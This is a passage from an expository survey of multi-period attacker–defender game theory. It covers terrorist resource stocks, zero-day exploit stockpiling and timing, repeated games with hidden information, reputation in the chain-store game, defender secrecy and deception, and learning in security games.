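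*Multi-period Defensive Resource Allocation Considering Equity and Possibly Non-strategic Attackers*, an earlier study with a similar model, found that a government's expected losses rise at an increasing rate as it has to share more of its budget equally, for instance by population or area. It also found that the government generally does better to plan for a strategic attacker, even when the chance of facing one who chooses targets without regard to the defences is well above half.

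Choosing between lasting and short-term defences can also help a defender mislead an attacker who can't see what she has built, as in the signalling game that *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) summarises.

### Attacking a resource before it grows

Attackers also build up capacity over time. *Ecology of terror defense* compares a terrorist group's capacity to a stock of pollution, which a government can control by slowing the inflow, cleaning up what is already there, or both. The article points out that the comparison is imperfect because terrorists, unlike pollution, respond to what the government does.

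*Whether to attack a terrorist's resource stock today or tomorrow* (Hausken, 2008) reverses the usual roles, with the terrorist defending a resource and the government trying to destroy it. In each of two periods, both sides choose their effort simultaneously, and the ratio formula gives the share of the resource that survives. What survives the first period is multiplied by a growth factor before the second. The terrorist maximises what survives minus what it spends on defence, while the government minimises what survives plus what it spends on the attack.

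Suppose both sides have the same unit cost of effort. In the last period, each spends a quarter of the resource's value, and half of the resource survives. The terrorist is left with a quarter of the value after his costs. The government's loss is three quarters of the value, which is the half that survives plus the quarter it spent.

With a growth factor a and no discounting, a unit that survives the first period is therefore worth 1 + a/4 to the terrorist but costs the government 1 + 3a/4. The government has more at stake, so it fights harder in the first period, and the gap widens as growth speeds up. Hausken's figures for a resource of 100 and a discount factor of 0.8 show the effect:

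| Growth factor | Government's first attack | Terrorist's first defence | Each side's spending in period 2 | Terrorist's net result, period 1 | Terrorist's net result, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 39 | 29 | 11 | 13 | 22 |
| 2.6 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 2 | 21 |
| 5 | 89 | 44 | 42 | −11 | 22 |

With a growth factor of 0, nothing is left for the second period, so the first row is the one-period game. A terrorist whose resource grows fivefold does no better overall than one whose resource doesn't grow, because the government attacks so much harder in response.

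Hausken's game stops at two periods, but the same calculation works further back. Without discounting, and starting from a resource of 100, the first period looks like this:

| Periods in the game | Attack, no growth | Defence, no growth | Share surviving | Attack, doubling each period | Defence, doubling each period | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50% |
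| 2 | 43 | 30 | 42% | 59 | 35 | 38% |
| 3 | 50 | 28 | 36% | 78 | 27 | 26% |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 33% | 70 | 18 | 20% |

Adding a second period changes the government's first attack a lot, and a third changes it a little more. With further periods, the first attack levels off or falls slightly. The terrorist defends harder in a two-period game than in a one-period game, but his effort drops in longer games because, as in the siege with costly effort, he will have to spend effort again in every later period to defend whatever he saves now.

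Hausken also considers a terrorist who can't run a loss in the first period, perhaps because his backers won't fund one. With no discounting, he would make a first-period loss once the growth factor passes 4/√3, or about 2.31 (growth of 131%). Above that threshold he gives up at once, and the government destroys the whole resource. Without the limit on first-period losses, the terrorist always defends and comes out ahead over the two periods, as the last row of Hausken's figures shows.

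With the funding limit, the government destroys the whole resource only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched. When the growth factor is 3.18 and the discount factor is 0.8, the government's cost per unit of effort must be between 0.43 and 1.49 times the terrorist's. Above that range, the government is too weak. Below it, the government is strong enough to keep the resource small in both periods, so it doesn't need to destroy it all early. If the government's cost per unit is a fifth of the terrorist's, only about 11% of the resource survives the first attack.

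Hausken uses the model to interpret Israel's restraint towards Hezbollah from 2000 until July 2006 and its large attack afterwards. On this reading, Israel at first held back because it was strong, then attacked when it saw Hezbollah's capacity growing faster and becoming cheaper to defend. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because Hausken doesn't measure growth or costs in either period.

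### When outside money decides who fights

Resources can also change for reasons that neither side controls. *Governments' and Terrorists' Defense and Attack in a T-Period Game* (Hausken and Zhuang, 2011) models a government and a terrorist who each divide their resources between attack and defence. The government moves first in every period. If the terrorist has few resources, the government attacks those resources hard enough to deter the terrorist and spends nothing on defending its own asset. If the terrorist has many resources, deterrence fails, and both sides attack and defend.

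The players then repeat this game for T periods and receive more money over time. The terrorist's funds may rise by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each period, or vary at random. After an attack, the government may receive extra money, which can deter the terrorist for some time.

Suppose the government can deter a terrorist as long as he has less than 10 in funds, and he starts with 4 and gains 1 each period. He stays quiet for six periods and attacks in every period from the seventh on. A five-period game would have no attacks, and a twenty-period game would have fourteen. Hausken and Zhuang's players are myopic, so adding periods does not change what they do in the earlier ones. It only gives the terrorist's funds more time to reach 10.

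Much of this would still hold if the players looked ahead. If the money comes from outside and neither side can affect it, the players' choices don't link the periods. Forward-looking players would then behave exactly like myopic ones, provided each period has only one equilibrium.

The case where attacks bring the government new money is different, because the terrorist's own action then affects his future. Suppose that every attack shuts him out for the next two periods, and that an attack is worth 1 in the first period, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. In a six-period game, a myopic terrorist attacks in periods 1 and 4 and earns 5, while a forward-looking one attacks in periods 3 and 6 and earns 9. In a three-period game, the forward-looking terrorist attacks only in the last period. So when attacks provoke a lasting response, the timing of attacks in the myopic game is a poor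 guide to when a patient opponent would attack.

### Dividing a stock over ten periods

In a related model, the terrorist has a fixed stock and decides how to spread it over T periods. Each period's amount is a constant multiple W of the one before. If W is below 1 he uses most of the stock early, if W is 1 he divides it evenly, and if W is above 1 he saves most of it for late in the game. If the stock is R, the first period gets

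$$R_1 = R\,\frac{1-W}{1-W^T}.$$

With 15 units, ten periods and W = 0.74, the attacker has 4.10 units in the first period, 3.04 in the second and 2.25 in the third, and the amounts keep shrinking to 0.27 in the tenth. The values of W at which he attacks only once imply that, in this example, the government can deter him whenever he has less than about 3 units. With W = 0.74 he therefore attacks in only the first two periods.

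An even split would give the terrorist 1.5 units per period, and the government would deter him each time. With moderate resources, he therefore does better to concentrate them early or late, though he then can't attack in between. With fewer than 3 units in total, he can't attack at all, however he divides them. With far more than 30, he does best to spread them evenly and attack in all ten periods. He attacks more in the early periods if he cares less about the future.

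The government would rather a very strong terrorist put all his units into one attack. In the 15-unit example, he gains the same from one attack whether he uses 4 units or nearly all 15, so any units above the minimum are wasted. The proportional rule for sequential battles doesn't apply here, because even a small effort had some chance of success in those battles, whereas here a force below the minimum doesn't attack.

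The number of periods matters for the same reason. If the terrorist splits 15 units evenly over four periods, he has 3.75 per period and can attack in every one. Over six periods, he has 2.5 per period and can't attack in any. If he bunches his units instead, he can attack in two of the six periods.

But part of this effect comes from the formula, which makes each amount a fixed multiple of the last. The attacker therefore can't put 3 units into each of five periods and nothing into the rest. If he could choose the amounts freely, he could make about five attacks in any game of five or more periods, and the length of the game would stop mattering. The model also fixes the schedule in advance, so the government can't destroy units that he is holding for later. In Hausken's two-period game the government can, which gives the attacker a strong reason not to hold them.

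### Saving for a stronger attack

*Defending against a terrorist who accumulates resources* (2011) directly models the choice to save, in a game with two periods. The terrorist saves if he expects few new resources in the second period, if saved resources grow quickly, or if he cares a lot about the future. His initial resources and both sides' costs also have to be in a middle range. This fits the pattern over ten periods, where only a terrorist of middling strength gains by bunching.

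In the model, the government always prefers that the terrorist be able to save resources, while the terrorist usually prefers not to have that option. He benefits from it only if saved resources grow very fast and he expects almost no new ones. An extra option can hurt a player whose opponent knows about it and adjusts, which is probably what happens here. If the terrorist can't save, the government has to expect him to use everything he has in the first period. If he can, the government may be able to shift some of the attack to a period when it can defend more cheaply.

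An attacker may also save up knowledge instead of weapons. In *Technology adoption, accumulation, and competition in multiperiod attacker-defender games* (2013), the defender can invest in technology, and the attacker can skip an attack to build up knowledge, resources or technology and improve his later chances. Such games are hard to solve exactly, so the paper uses a simplified form of dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end as backward induction does. It compares the solution with simple rules of thumb and finds that players can do very badly if they ignore the timing of investment.

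A simple example with a passive defender gives an idea of how much timing can matter. An attack succeeds with probability 0.2, and each period that the attacker spends building adds 0.1 to his chance in every later attack. If he builds in the first k of T periods, he expects (T − k)(0.2 + 0.1k) successes, and his best plans are:

| Periods in the game | Periods spent building first | Expected successes | Expected successes if he always attacks |
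|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

In a ten-period game, the attacker stays quiet for the first four periods and then attacks in each of the last six. If he always attacked, he would lose no successes over two periods but almost half of them over ten. The defender could easily mistake the four quiet periods for successful deterrence. In a counterterrorism model with no last period, such lulls recur in cycles.

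### Stockpiled software exploits

A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the defender doesn't know about yet. An attacker who has one can use it now or keep it, and *A Two-Period Game Theoretic Model of Zero-Day Attacks with Stockpiling* (2020) works out when keeping it makes sense. Let b₁ and b₂ be the cost of making an exploit in each period, β the attacker's discount factor, and δ the share of its value that a stored exploit keeps. He stores exploits only if

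$$b_1 \le \beta\,\delta\,b_2.$$

A stored exploit saves the attacker from making δ new ones in the second period, which is worth βδb₂ to him today. If β is 0.9 and δ is 0.8, he stores exploits only if they will cost at least 1.39 times as much to make next period. The paper allows δ to be above 1, since an exploit can become more useful as circumstances change. If δ is not above 1, he stores exploits only when costs are rising, so looking ahead alone gives him no reason to hoard.

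Waiting longer doesn't help the attacker either. Keeping an exploit for five periods at the same rates would be worthwhile only if the cost of making one rose more than fivefold.

In the paper's baseline case, the asset is worth 2 to each side and all costs are 1. Both sides spend 0.875 in the first period and 0.25 in the second, and the attacker stores nothing. The first period gets more because the share of the asset that each side wins then determines what it has to fight for in the second. The pattern changes in an unexpected way as exploits become cheaper to make in the first period, when the attacker's budget is 1:

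| Cost per exploit in period 1 (1 in period 2) | Attacker's plan |
|---|---|
| above 1 | stores nothing |
| 0.94 to 1 | attacks, and stores what the rest of the budget allows |
| 0.74 to 0.94 | spends the whole budget on attacks now |
| 0.63 to 0.74 | attacks, and stores some exploits |
| below 0.63 | stores enough to stop the defender from defending in period 2 |

The attacker stops storing in the middle range because the first-period fight matters more there, and he spends all his money on it. Once exploits are cheap enough, he has money left over to store again.

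The last row describes deterrence by stockpile. If the defender's asset is worth V and she faces a stock of size x, her first small amount of defence gains her V/x per unit of effort. If that is less than the unit cost, she doesn't defend at all. Deterrence requires her to know how large the stock is, which is a strange assumption for zero-day exploits, since they are valuable because she doesn't know about them. The rule for when to store doesn't depend on deterrence and is more believable.

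The two-period model also assumes that an exploit can be used only once. Some exploits survive being used, while others become worthless before anyone uses them. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when the holder should use an exploit, given that using it now may prevent its use later. The best time depends on the current stakes and two properties of the exploit. Persistence is the chance that it will still work next period if it isn't used now, and stealth is the chance that it will still work if it is. The holder should use it once the stakes pass a threshold. As The Conversation's *New cyber attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet* explains, this threshold rises with persistence and falls with stealth.

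With a fixed number of periods, the threshold also depends on how many are left. Suppose the stakes in each period are a random number between 0 and 1, persistence is 0.9, and there is no discounting. The holder should use the exploit if the stakes are above:

| Periods left | Stealth 0.3 | Stealth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

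In the last period, an attacker with an unused exploit will use it however low the stakes, since it will be worthless afterwards. With more time left, he waits until the stakes are high, particularly if the exploit has low stealth, meaning that using it is likely to reveal it. Even then, having more than five periods left changes his strategy little, because someone may discover the exploit while he waits. If the stakes were the same in every period, he would use it immediately.

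## Hidden information, signals and reputation

An attack can reveal what the attacker knows. If a spy keeps breaking into one of two offices, the defender can guess that it holds the documents. Each side's beliefs about the other are therefore part of the game's state, just like unspent money or surviving aircraft. An action that helps one side today may change the other side's beliefs in a way that hurts it in every later period.

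### An attacker with a secret

Maschler, who solved the inspection game, studied this problem with Robert Aumann in the 1960s. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), the theory began in their reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their model, two sides play the same zero-sum game in every period, but only one side knows which game it is. The other side sees the moves but not the payoffs.

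*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) surveys this work and gives an example that translates easily into attack and defence. One of two sites is valuable and the other is worthless. The attacker knows which is which, but the defender thinks each is equally likely to be valuable. In every period, the attacker strikes one site and the defender guards one, each without first seeing the other's choice. The attacker gets 1 if he strikes the valuable site while it is unguarded, and 0 otherwise. The defender sees where he struck but never learns whether he got anything, so the example fits theft of information better than bombing.

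In a single period, the attacker strikes the valuable site. The defender can only guess at random which of the two sites to defend, so he succeeds half the time and the game is worth 1/2 to him.

In a game with two periods, an attacker who strikes the valuable site at once expects 1/2 in the first period and nothing in the second, because the defender then knows which site to guard. He does better to choose his first target by tossing a coin. He then hits the valuable site half the time and finds it unguarded half of those times, so he expects 1/4 in the first period. Because the defender has learned nothing, he can use his knowledge in the second period and expect another 1/2, for a total of 3/4 instead of 1/2.

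In a longer game he can hide his knowledge until the last period or leak a little of it on the way. Solving the game backwards gives his average payoff per period:

| Periods | Uses his knowledge at once | Hides it until the last period | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.321 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.292 | 0.301 |
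| 100 | 0.005 | 0.253 | about 0.255 |

When the game lasts four or more periods, the attacker gains by leaking some of what he knows. In the first period of a four-period game, his best plan is to strike the valuable site with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. He succeeds slightly more often, and the defender's belief that the site he struck is the valuable one rises only from 1/2 to 4/7, which isn't enough to hurt him later.

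The attacker should reveal less about which site is valuable when the game is longer. Suppose he strikes the valuable site with probability 1/2 + η and T periods remain after this one. He gains η/2 now, but the defender's belief moves by η, which lowers his payoff by about η² in each later period. The best η is therefore about 1/(4T). With a hundred periods to go, he acts almost as if he didn't know which site was valuable, and his average payoff falls towards 1/4.

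### What a secret is worth in a long game

Aumann and Maschler proved a general result. Let p describe the uninformed side's beliefs, and let u(p) be the value of the one-period game if neither side knew anything beyond p. The informed side can always earn u(p) per period by ignoring what he knows. Let cav u be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, where a concave function is one whose graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. As the number of periods T grows, the average value per period, $v_T(p)$, approaches cav u(p). Renault gives the bounds

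$$\text{cav}\,u(p)\;\le\; v_T(p)\;\le\;\text{cav}\,u(p)+\frac{M}{\sqrt T}\sum_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)},$$

where M is the size of the largest payoff and $p_k$ is the probability of the k-th possible game. The value never rises as the game gets longer, because extra periods can only wear down the advantage of knowing more.

In the two-site game, u(p) = p(1−p), where p is the probability that the first site is the valuable one. This function is already concave, so the limit is its value at 1/2, which is 1/4. By the formula, the average is at most 0.35 over 100 periods and 0.26 over 10,000.

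The square root arises because a belief updated by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is on average the same tomorrow as it is today. Such a belief can't keep making large moves, because the expected squares of all its changes add up to at most $p_k(1-p_k)$, however many periods there are. The informed side's extra gain in any period is at most M times the expected size of the change in the other side's belief. Over T periods these expected sizes add up to at most a multiple of √T, so the average extra gain per period shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

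Zamir (1971), in *On the relation between finitely and infinitely repeated games with incomplete information*, showed that in some games the gain shrinks that slowly. In others it shrinks like (log T)/T or 1/T. The two-site game appears to be in the (log T)/T group. By the calculation above, the Tth period adds about 1/(16T) to what the attacker could earn by hiding everything, and these additions sum to a multiple of log T. That explains why he earns only about 0.255 per period over 100 periods, well below the bound of 0.35.

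### Revealing part of a secret

Sometimes the informed side does best by giving away some of his information and keeping the rest. In another of Renault's examples, the two possible games are equally likely. The informed side chooses a row and his opponent chooses a column, and his payoffs are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
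| Game B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If he reveals which game it is, his opponent plays middle in game A and left in game B, and he gets 0. If he reveals nothing, she plays right, which gives him an average of 0. He does better by choosing the top row with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B, and then playing the same row for the rest of the game. When she sees the top row, she believes that the game is A with probability 3/4. The three columns now give him 3, 1 and 1 on average, so he earns at least 1 per period. The same holds for the bottom row, with the two games swapped. He reveals this much information in the first period and nothing afterwards, however many periods the game has.

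*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that the maxmin value, the most that the maximising side can guarantee, is still cav u for long-run payoffs other than the average.

### Defending without knowing

Renault describes a strategy, due to Blackwell and Kohlberg, that keeps the attacker's average payoff close to the limit in any long game without requiring the defender to work out the attacker's strategy. In the two-site game, she counts how often he has struck each site while it was unguarded. If only one count is above a quarter of the periods so far, she guards that site. If both are, she guards each site with a probability proportional to how far its count exceeds that threshold. If neither is, she can guard either site. Over a long game, both counts end up at or below about a quarter of the periods, so it doesn't matter which site is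 the valuable one.

The theory becomes harder if each side knows something that the other doesn't. Jean-François Mertens and Zamir proved that the values of the T-period games still approach a limit as T grows. But there may be no single plan that secures this limit in every sufficiently long game. In one of their examples, one side's best such plan guarantees it −1/4 per period, while the other side's best such plan can only hold the first side to 0. Sides that know the exact length can improve on these guarantees by fitting their plans to it.

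### The chain-store paradox

In Aumann and Maschler's games, the informed player mostly tries to reveal as little as possible. A defender may instead want to create a false belief, for example by hitting back at early attackers so that later ones think she always will. Intuitively, this should work better when many attackers are still to come.

According to the theory of repeated games, the firm in the market game from the first section can't deter later rivals by fighting early ones. It accommodates every rival, even with a hundred rounds to play, because fighting in one round can't change what happens in the next. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people actually behave.

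*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps the players rational but makes the later attackers slightly unsure that fighting back leaves the defender worse off.

### A defender who may be tough

In this game the rival is the attacker and the firm is the defender. In each round, an attacker decides whether to strike. If he doesn't, he gets 0 and the defender gets a, which is more than 1. If he strikes and she gives way, he gets b, a number between 0 and 1, and she gets 0. If she fights back, he gets b − 1 and she gets −1. Her payoffs here are those of a weak defender, but there is a small probability that she is tough, meaning that she prefers fighting to giving way. She knows which she is, and everyone sees what happened in earlier rounds. It makes no difference whether she faces one attacker many times or a new one in each round.

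A tough defender always fights back, so if a defender gives way even once, everyone knows that she is weak, and she is attacked in every remaining round. A weak defender who fights back loses 1 now to avoid this.

Kreps and Wilson show that with n rounds left, including the current one, the attacker stays away if he believes the defender is tough with probability above $b^n$, and strikes if that probability is lower. Since $b^n$ shrinks quickly as n grows, even a slight suspicion that she is tough is enough to protect her when many rounds remain.

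Suppose b is 0.5 and the attackers begin with a belief of 0.01. With seven rounds left, the threshold is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, which is below that belief, so the attacker stays away. With six left, the threshold is about 0.016, which is above it, so he attacks. Only the last six rounds are contested. Lengthening the game just adds quiet rounds at the start, so a 20-round game has 14 of them and a 100-round game has 94.

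The number of contested rounds depends on the initial belief and on b:

| Initial belief that she is tough | Contested rounds, b = 0.5 | Contested rounds, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 43 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 65 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 131 |

When b is 0.9, an attacker gains 0.9 if the defender gives way and loses only 0.1 if she fights back, so he must believe much more strongly that she will fight before he stays away. But making the attacker's belief ten thousand times smaller only roughly triples the number of contested rounds.

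### Why a small doubt goes so far

An attacker expects to earn b minus the chance that the defender fights back, so he attacks only if that chance is at most b. If she does fight back, Bayes' rule raises the belief that she is tough by a factor of at least 1/b. With b = 0.5, each attack she fights off at least doubles the belief. Starting from 0.01, the belief can double only six times, to 0.64, because a seventh doubling would take it above 1, so the attackers can't test her indefinitely.

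The contested phase begins with six rounds left, when the attacker strikes. A weak defender fights back with probability 0.31, so the total chance of a fight, including the chance that she is tough, is 0.32. The attacker expects to earn 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. If she gives way, attackers strike in the other five rounds as well. If she fights, the attackers' estimate of the probability that she is tough rises from 0.01 to 0.031, the threshold with five rounds left. The next attacker is then indifferent and stays away with probability 1/a. With seven rounds left, the chance of a fight would have been 0.64, and an attacker would have expected to lose 0.14.

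A weak defender thus almost never has to fight during the quiet rounds, since her willingness to fight keeps the attackers away. She is willing to fight when many rounds remain because giving way would save her 1 but lose her *a* in each remaining quiet round. Near the end she has too little left to protect, so she starts giving way at random.

If the attackers have no doubt, so that their belief is exactly 0, the defender earns nothing in any round, as in Selten's argument. But if their belief is one in a million, her average payoff per round approaches a as the game gets longer.

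Kreps and Wilson point out that even if every attacker knows the defender is weak, she may still fight to keep up her reputation among the others, as long as the attackers aren't sure that the others know it too. Each attacker therefore stays away. The chain-store paradox requires everyone to know that she is weak, to know that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which is a very strong assumption for any real conflict.

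A defender who cares little about the future doesn't build a reputation. If the discount factor is below 1/(a+1), a weak defender gives way at the first attack, and the attackers strike whenever they think the probability that the defender is strong is below b, however many rounds are left.

### When the doubt is a choice of the modeller

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a tough defender always fights, so that a single failure to fight exposes a weak one. Kreps and Wilson concede that this makes reputation fragile and therefore more valuable. They also suspect that a modeller could get almost any behaviour out of a long game by choosing the right small initial doubt, and that game theory gives no basis for choosing it. An analyst who assumed a small chance that the defender never fights back would not get the same deterrence.

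The attackers in this model learn only from the defender's own actions. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds outside news, such as a leaked report on the defender's finances, which arrives at the end of every period and gives some indication of whether she is tough. A longer game makes a reputation for toughness more valuable, but it also gives the news more time to destroy a weak defender's reputation, because the news will eventually make everyone almost certain that she is weak.

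Which effect is stronger depends on the cost of fighting. Dilmé and Kolb prove that for any given news process, there is a threshold for this cost. Below it, attackers still stay away in the early periods of a sufficiently long game, even if they initially see only a tiny chance that the defender is tough. Above the threshold, they don't stay away, however long the game is. The threshold stays finite even if the defender is almost perfectly patient. Dilmé and Kolb's model gives Kreps and Wilson's result when news is useless and Selten's when news is perfectly revealing. For a real defender whose weakness is hard to hide, adding rounds may therefore deter attackers much less than the original model suggests.

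### When the attacker also has a reputation

Suppose now that a single attacker plays every round and, like the defender, may be tough, meaning that he gains from striking even if the defender fights back. Kreps and Wilson show that the two sides play a game of chicken, in which each usually keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first. An attacker who plays only once doesn't do this, because he has no later rounds in which to benefit from a reputation.

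They solve this case with rounds so short that time is effectively continuous. Suppose b is 0.5, a is 2, and each side initially thinks the other is tough with probability 0.01. The attacker then has a 90% chance of giving up at the outset. If he strikes instead, the defender's belief that he is tough jumps from 0.01 to 0.1. Both sides then fight on, each with a small chance of giving in at any moment. If both are tough, they fight through 99% of the game before each can be sure that the other is tough.

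In this version, with uncertainty on both sides, doubling the length of the game doubles what each side gains from winning the contest and how long the fight lasts, but doesn't change the chances of each outcome. With uncertainty on one side only, a longer game only adds rounds without an attack.

### Truth, secrecy or deception

Defenders can also try to influence attackers' beliefs by what they say. Zhuang and colleagues model a defender who can tell the truth, lie or say nothing about her defence in each period. She knows which of two types she is, while the attacker initially believes with probability 0.9 that she is the first type.

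In each period the defender chooses between short-term spending, such as police patrols, and a lasting defence. In the baseline, patrols give 2 units of protection for that period only, while a lasting defence gives 1 unit now and half a unit in the next period. She can announce either one or keep her choice secret. A true announcement is free, secrecy costs 1 and a lie costs 2, so she has no reason to hide or misstate her choice unless doing so changes what the attacker does. He hears the announcement and decides whether to strike. The target is worth 20 and an attack takes 1 unit of effort, as in the earlier patrol example, and the discount factor is 0.9.

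The attacker learns about her type from the announcement and from the result of an attack. Suppose the first type is weak, with patrols worth 2, and the second is strong, with patrols worth 4. An attack on a patrolled target then succeeds with probability 1/3 against the weak type and 1/5 against the strong one. After a failed attack, the chance that the defender is weak is

$$\frac{0.9\times\frac23}{0.9\times\frac23+0.1\times\frac45}=0.88.$$

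After a successful attack it is 0.94, which the paper's algorithm rounds down to 0.93, so he learns little from one attack. If the types differ only in how much the target is worth, he learns nothing from the result, because the target's value doesn't affect the odds of success.

With two periods, and assuming that the attacker sees at the start of the second period what the defence really was in the first, the paper reports these results for weak and strong patrols:

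| Cost of attacking | First-period announcements | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | both types tell the truth | attacks in both periods |
| 4 | strong type keeps her defence secret, weak type tells the truth | attacks in the first period, then only the weak type |
| 6 | strong type keeps it secret, weak type does so one time in three | attacks after an announcement of patrols, and 17 times in 20 after secrecy |
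| 8 | both types tell the truth | never attacks |

Both strong and weak defenders use patrols throughout. The defender gains nothing by hiding information if attack costs are so low that the attacker always strikes or so high that he never does. At intermediate costs, a strong defender uses secrecy in the first period to signal her strength, and the attacker does not strike her in the second. If the second period matters little to her, she does not send this signal.

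Zhuang and colleagues find the same pattern when the defender types differ in how much their target is worth. If the first type's target is worth only 10 and the attack cost is 4, she keeps her defence secret so that the attacker will lose interest.

These secrecy results look fragile. When attacking costs 4, a weak defender could copy the strong one's silence. This would cost her 1 but prevent a second-period attack that costs her about 6 after discounting. The algorithm seems to miss this because it recalculates the attacker's belief whenever a defender changes her signal, as if he could tell she had switched. When attacking costs 6, the probability of 17/20 makes a weak defender indifferent between telling the truth and keeping quiet only if she ignores the second period. Over both periods, she expects to lose 12.7 by telling the truth and at most 9.3 by keeping quiet, so she would always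 keep quiet.

### Lying about a lasting defence

The results on deception hold up better. Here the two types' patrols are equally effective, but patrols cost the second type an extra 4, for example because her voters dislike them. Lasting defences cost both types the same.

| Cost of attacking | First period | Second period | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | each type uses her cheaper defence and says so | the same | both periods |
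| 6 | both types build a lasting defence and say so | first type patrols, second type builds but announces patrols | first period only |
| 8 | first type patrols, second type builds but announces patrols | each uses her cheaper defence and says so | none |
| 10 | each uses her cheaper defence and says so | the same | none |

If an attack costs 8, the attacker would strike a target that he knew had only a new lasting defence, because he would gain 10 on average. When he hears "patrols", he thinks there is a 90% chance that the claim is true, so he expects to gain only 7 and does not attack. The second type of defender saves the cost of patrols and keeps half a unit of protection for the next period, which is just enough to deter the attacker once he knows the truth.

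Adding a second period also changes what an honest defender does. At an attack cost of 6, the first type would use patrols in a one-period game and expect to lose 6.7. With two periods, she builds a lasting defence first, although this raises her expected first-period loss to 10. In the second period, the leftover protection and added patrols together deter the attacker. If she used patrols in both periods, she would expect to lose 12.7 in total.

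In that second period, the second type lies about her patrols, and the lie deters the attacker only because few defenders are of her type. He expects to gain 5.9 from attacking, just under his cost of 6. If he thought more than one defender in eight was of the second type, her announcement would not deter him.

If the attacker sees past defences, a lie that separates the two types of defender works for only one period. In the next, he compares what she said with what she did and learns her type. Zhuang and colleagues also solve a version in which he never sees the earlier defence or the result of an earlier attack. In that version, when attacking costs 9, the second type builds lasting defences but announces patrols in both periods, and he never attacks. When attacking costs 8, she lies only in the first period.

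An extensive computer search found no example of secrecy or deception when the hidden information, such as how well a lasting defence carries over or how patient the defender is, affected only later payoffs.

### More periods and random choices

Zhuang and colleagues did nearly all their calculations for two periods. They considered at most three when the attacker can't see past defences, because the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of periods. They found secrecy and deception to be rarer in the model than in practice, and suggest that real attackers are less rational and less well informed than those in the model. They also expect both to appear in more cases if defenders can randomise, which their algorithm doesn't allow. The model therefore gives clear reasons for a defender to lie once, but little guidance on how often she should lie over ten periods. She might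 have to tell the truth for a while to be believed later, and Zhuang and colleagues leave such effects on her credibility to future work.

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that allows longer games and random choices but leaves out spoken announcements. Only the defender knows which of several sites is the real asset. At each step she sends resources to one site, while the attacker moves across a network towards the site he thinks is real. He sees where the resources go and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. She wants as many resources as possible at the real asset when the game ends.

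Resources that the defender sends to a decoy do nothing for the real asset, but they may mislead the attacker and give her more time. In this model, she therefore uses deception only when the extra time is worth more than those resources. She has no reason to fund a decoy in the last period, because the attacker has no later move for it to influence. Pan and colleagues show that solving a single linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, gives the equilibrium for any number of candidate sites, including the probability that she funds each one.

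All of these attackers understand the equilibrium and update their beliefs correctly. If the defender simply learns from past attacks, an attacker can also use the early periods to mislead her.

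## Learning an opponent over repeated rounds

In the previous section, defenders and attackers know which payoffs an opponent might have and how an opponent with those payoffs would play. A real defender may know much less, but she can watch which targets attackers choose, estimate what they want and adjust her plan. Learning this way takes several rounds, so its value depends on the length of the game.

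*Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) gives an example in which a defender learns the attacker's type in one round. She has one guard for two sites and loses 1 whenever the attacker strikes an unguarded site. The attacker may be a generalist, who gains 1 from striking either site when it is unguarded, or a specialist, who gains only at site 1. She commits to guarding site 1 with probability 2/3 and site 2 with probability 1/3, and the attacker sees these odds. A generalist then strikes site 2, where he expects to gain 2/3 instead of 1/3, while a specialist strikes site 1. From the next round on, the defender can plan for the type she faces. Against a generalist, her best plan is to guard each site half the time and lose 1/2 per round. Against a specialist, she guards site 1 almost always and loses almost nothing.

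Some games are too short for such a test. Blum and colleagues change the example so that a wrong guess can cause a large loss. Suppose the defender loses 10 if site 1 is attacked while unguarded, and 1 if site 2 is. One type of attacker values site 1 twice as much as site 2, the other values them equally, and the two types are equally likely. If she guards site 1 two thirds of the time, both types attack site 2, and she loses 2/3 per round on average. If she guards it slightly less often, only the first type switches to site 1, so she learns which type he is.

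The defender loses an extra 8/3 by running the test if the attacker is the first type. If he is the second, she can guard the sites equally afterwards and lose 1/6 less in every later round. She should therefore run the test only if the game has at least 18 rounds. If she loses 100 from an attack on an unguarded site 1, the game must have at least 198 rounds.

### Regret

Regret is a common measure of a learner's performance. It is the total payoff that the defender would have earned by using in every round the best single plan chosen with hindsight, minus what she actually earned.

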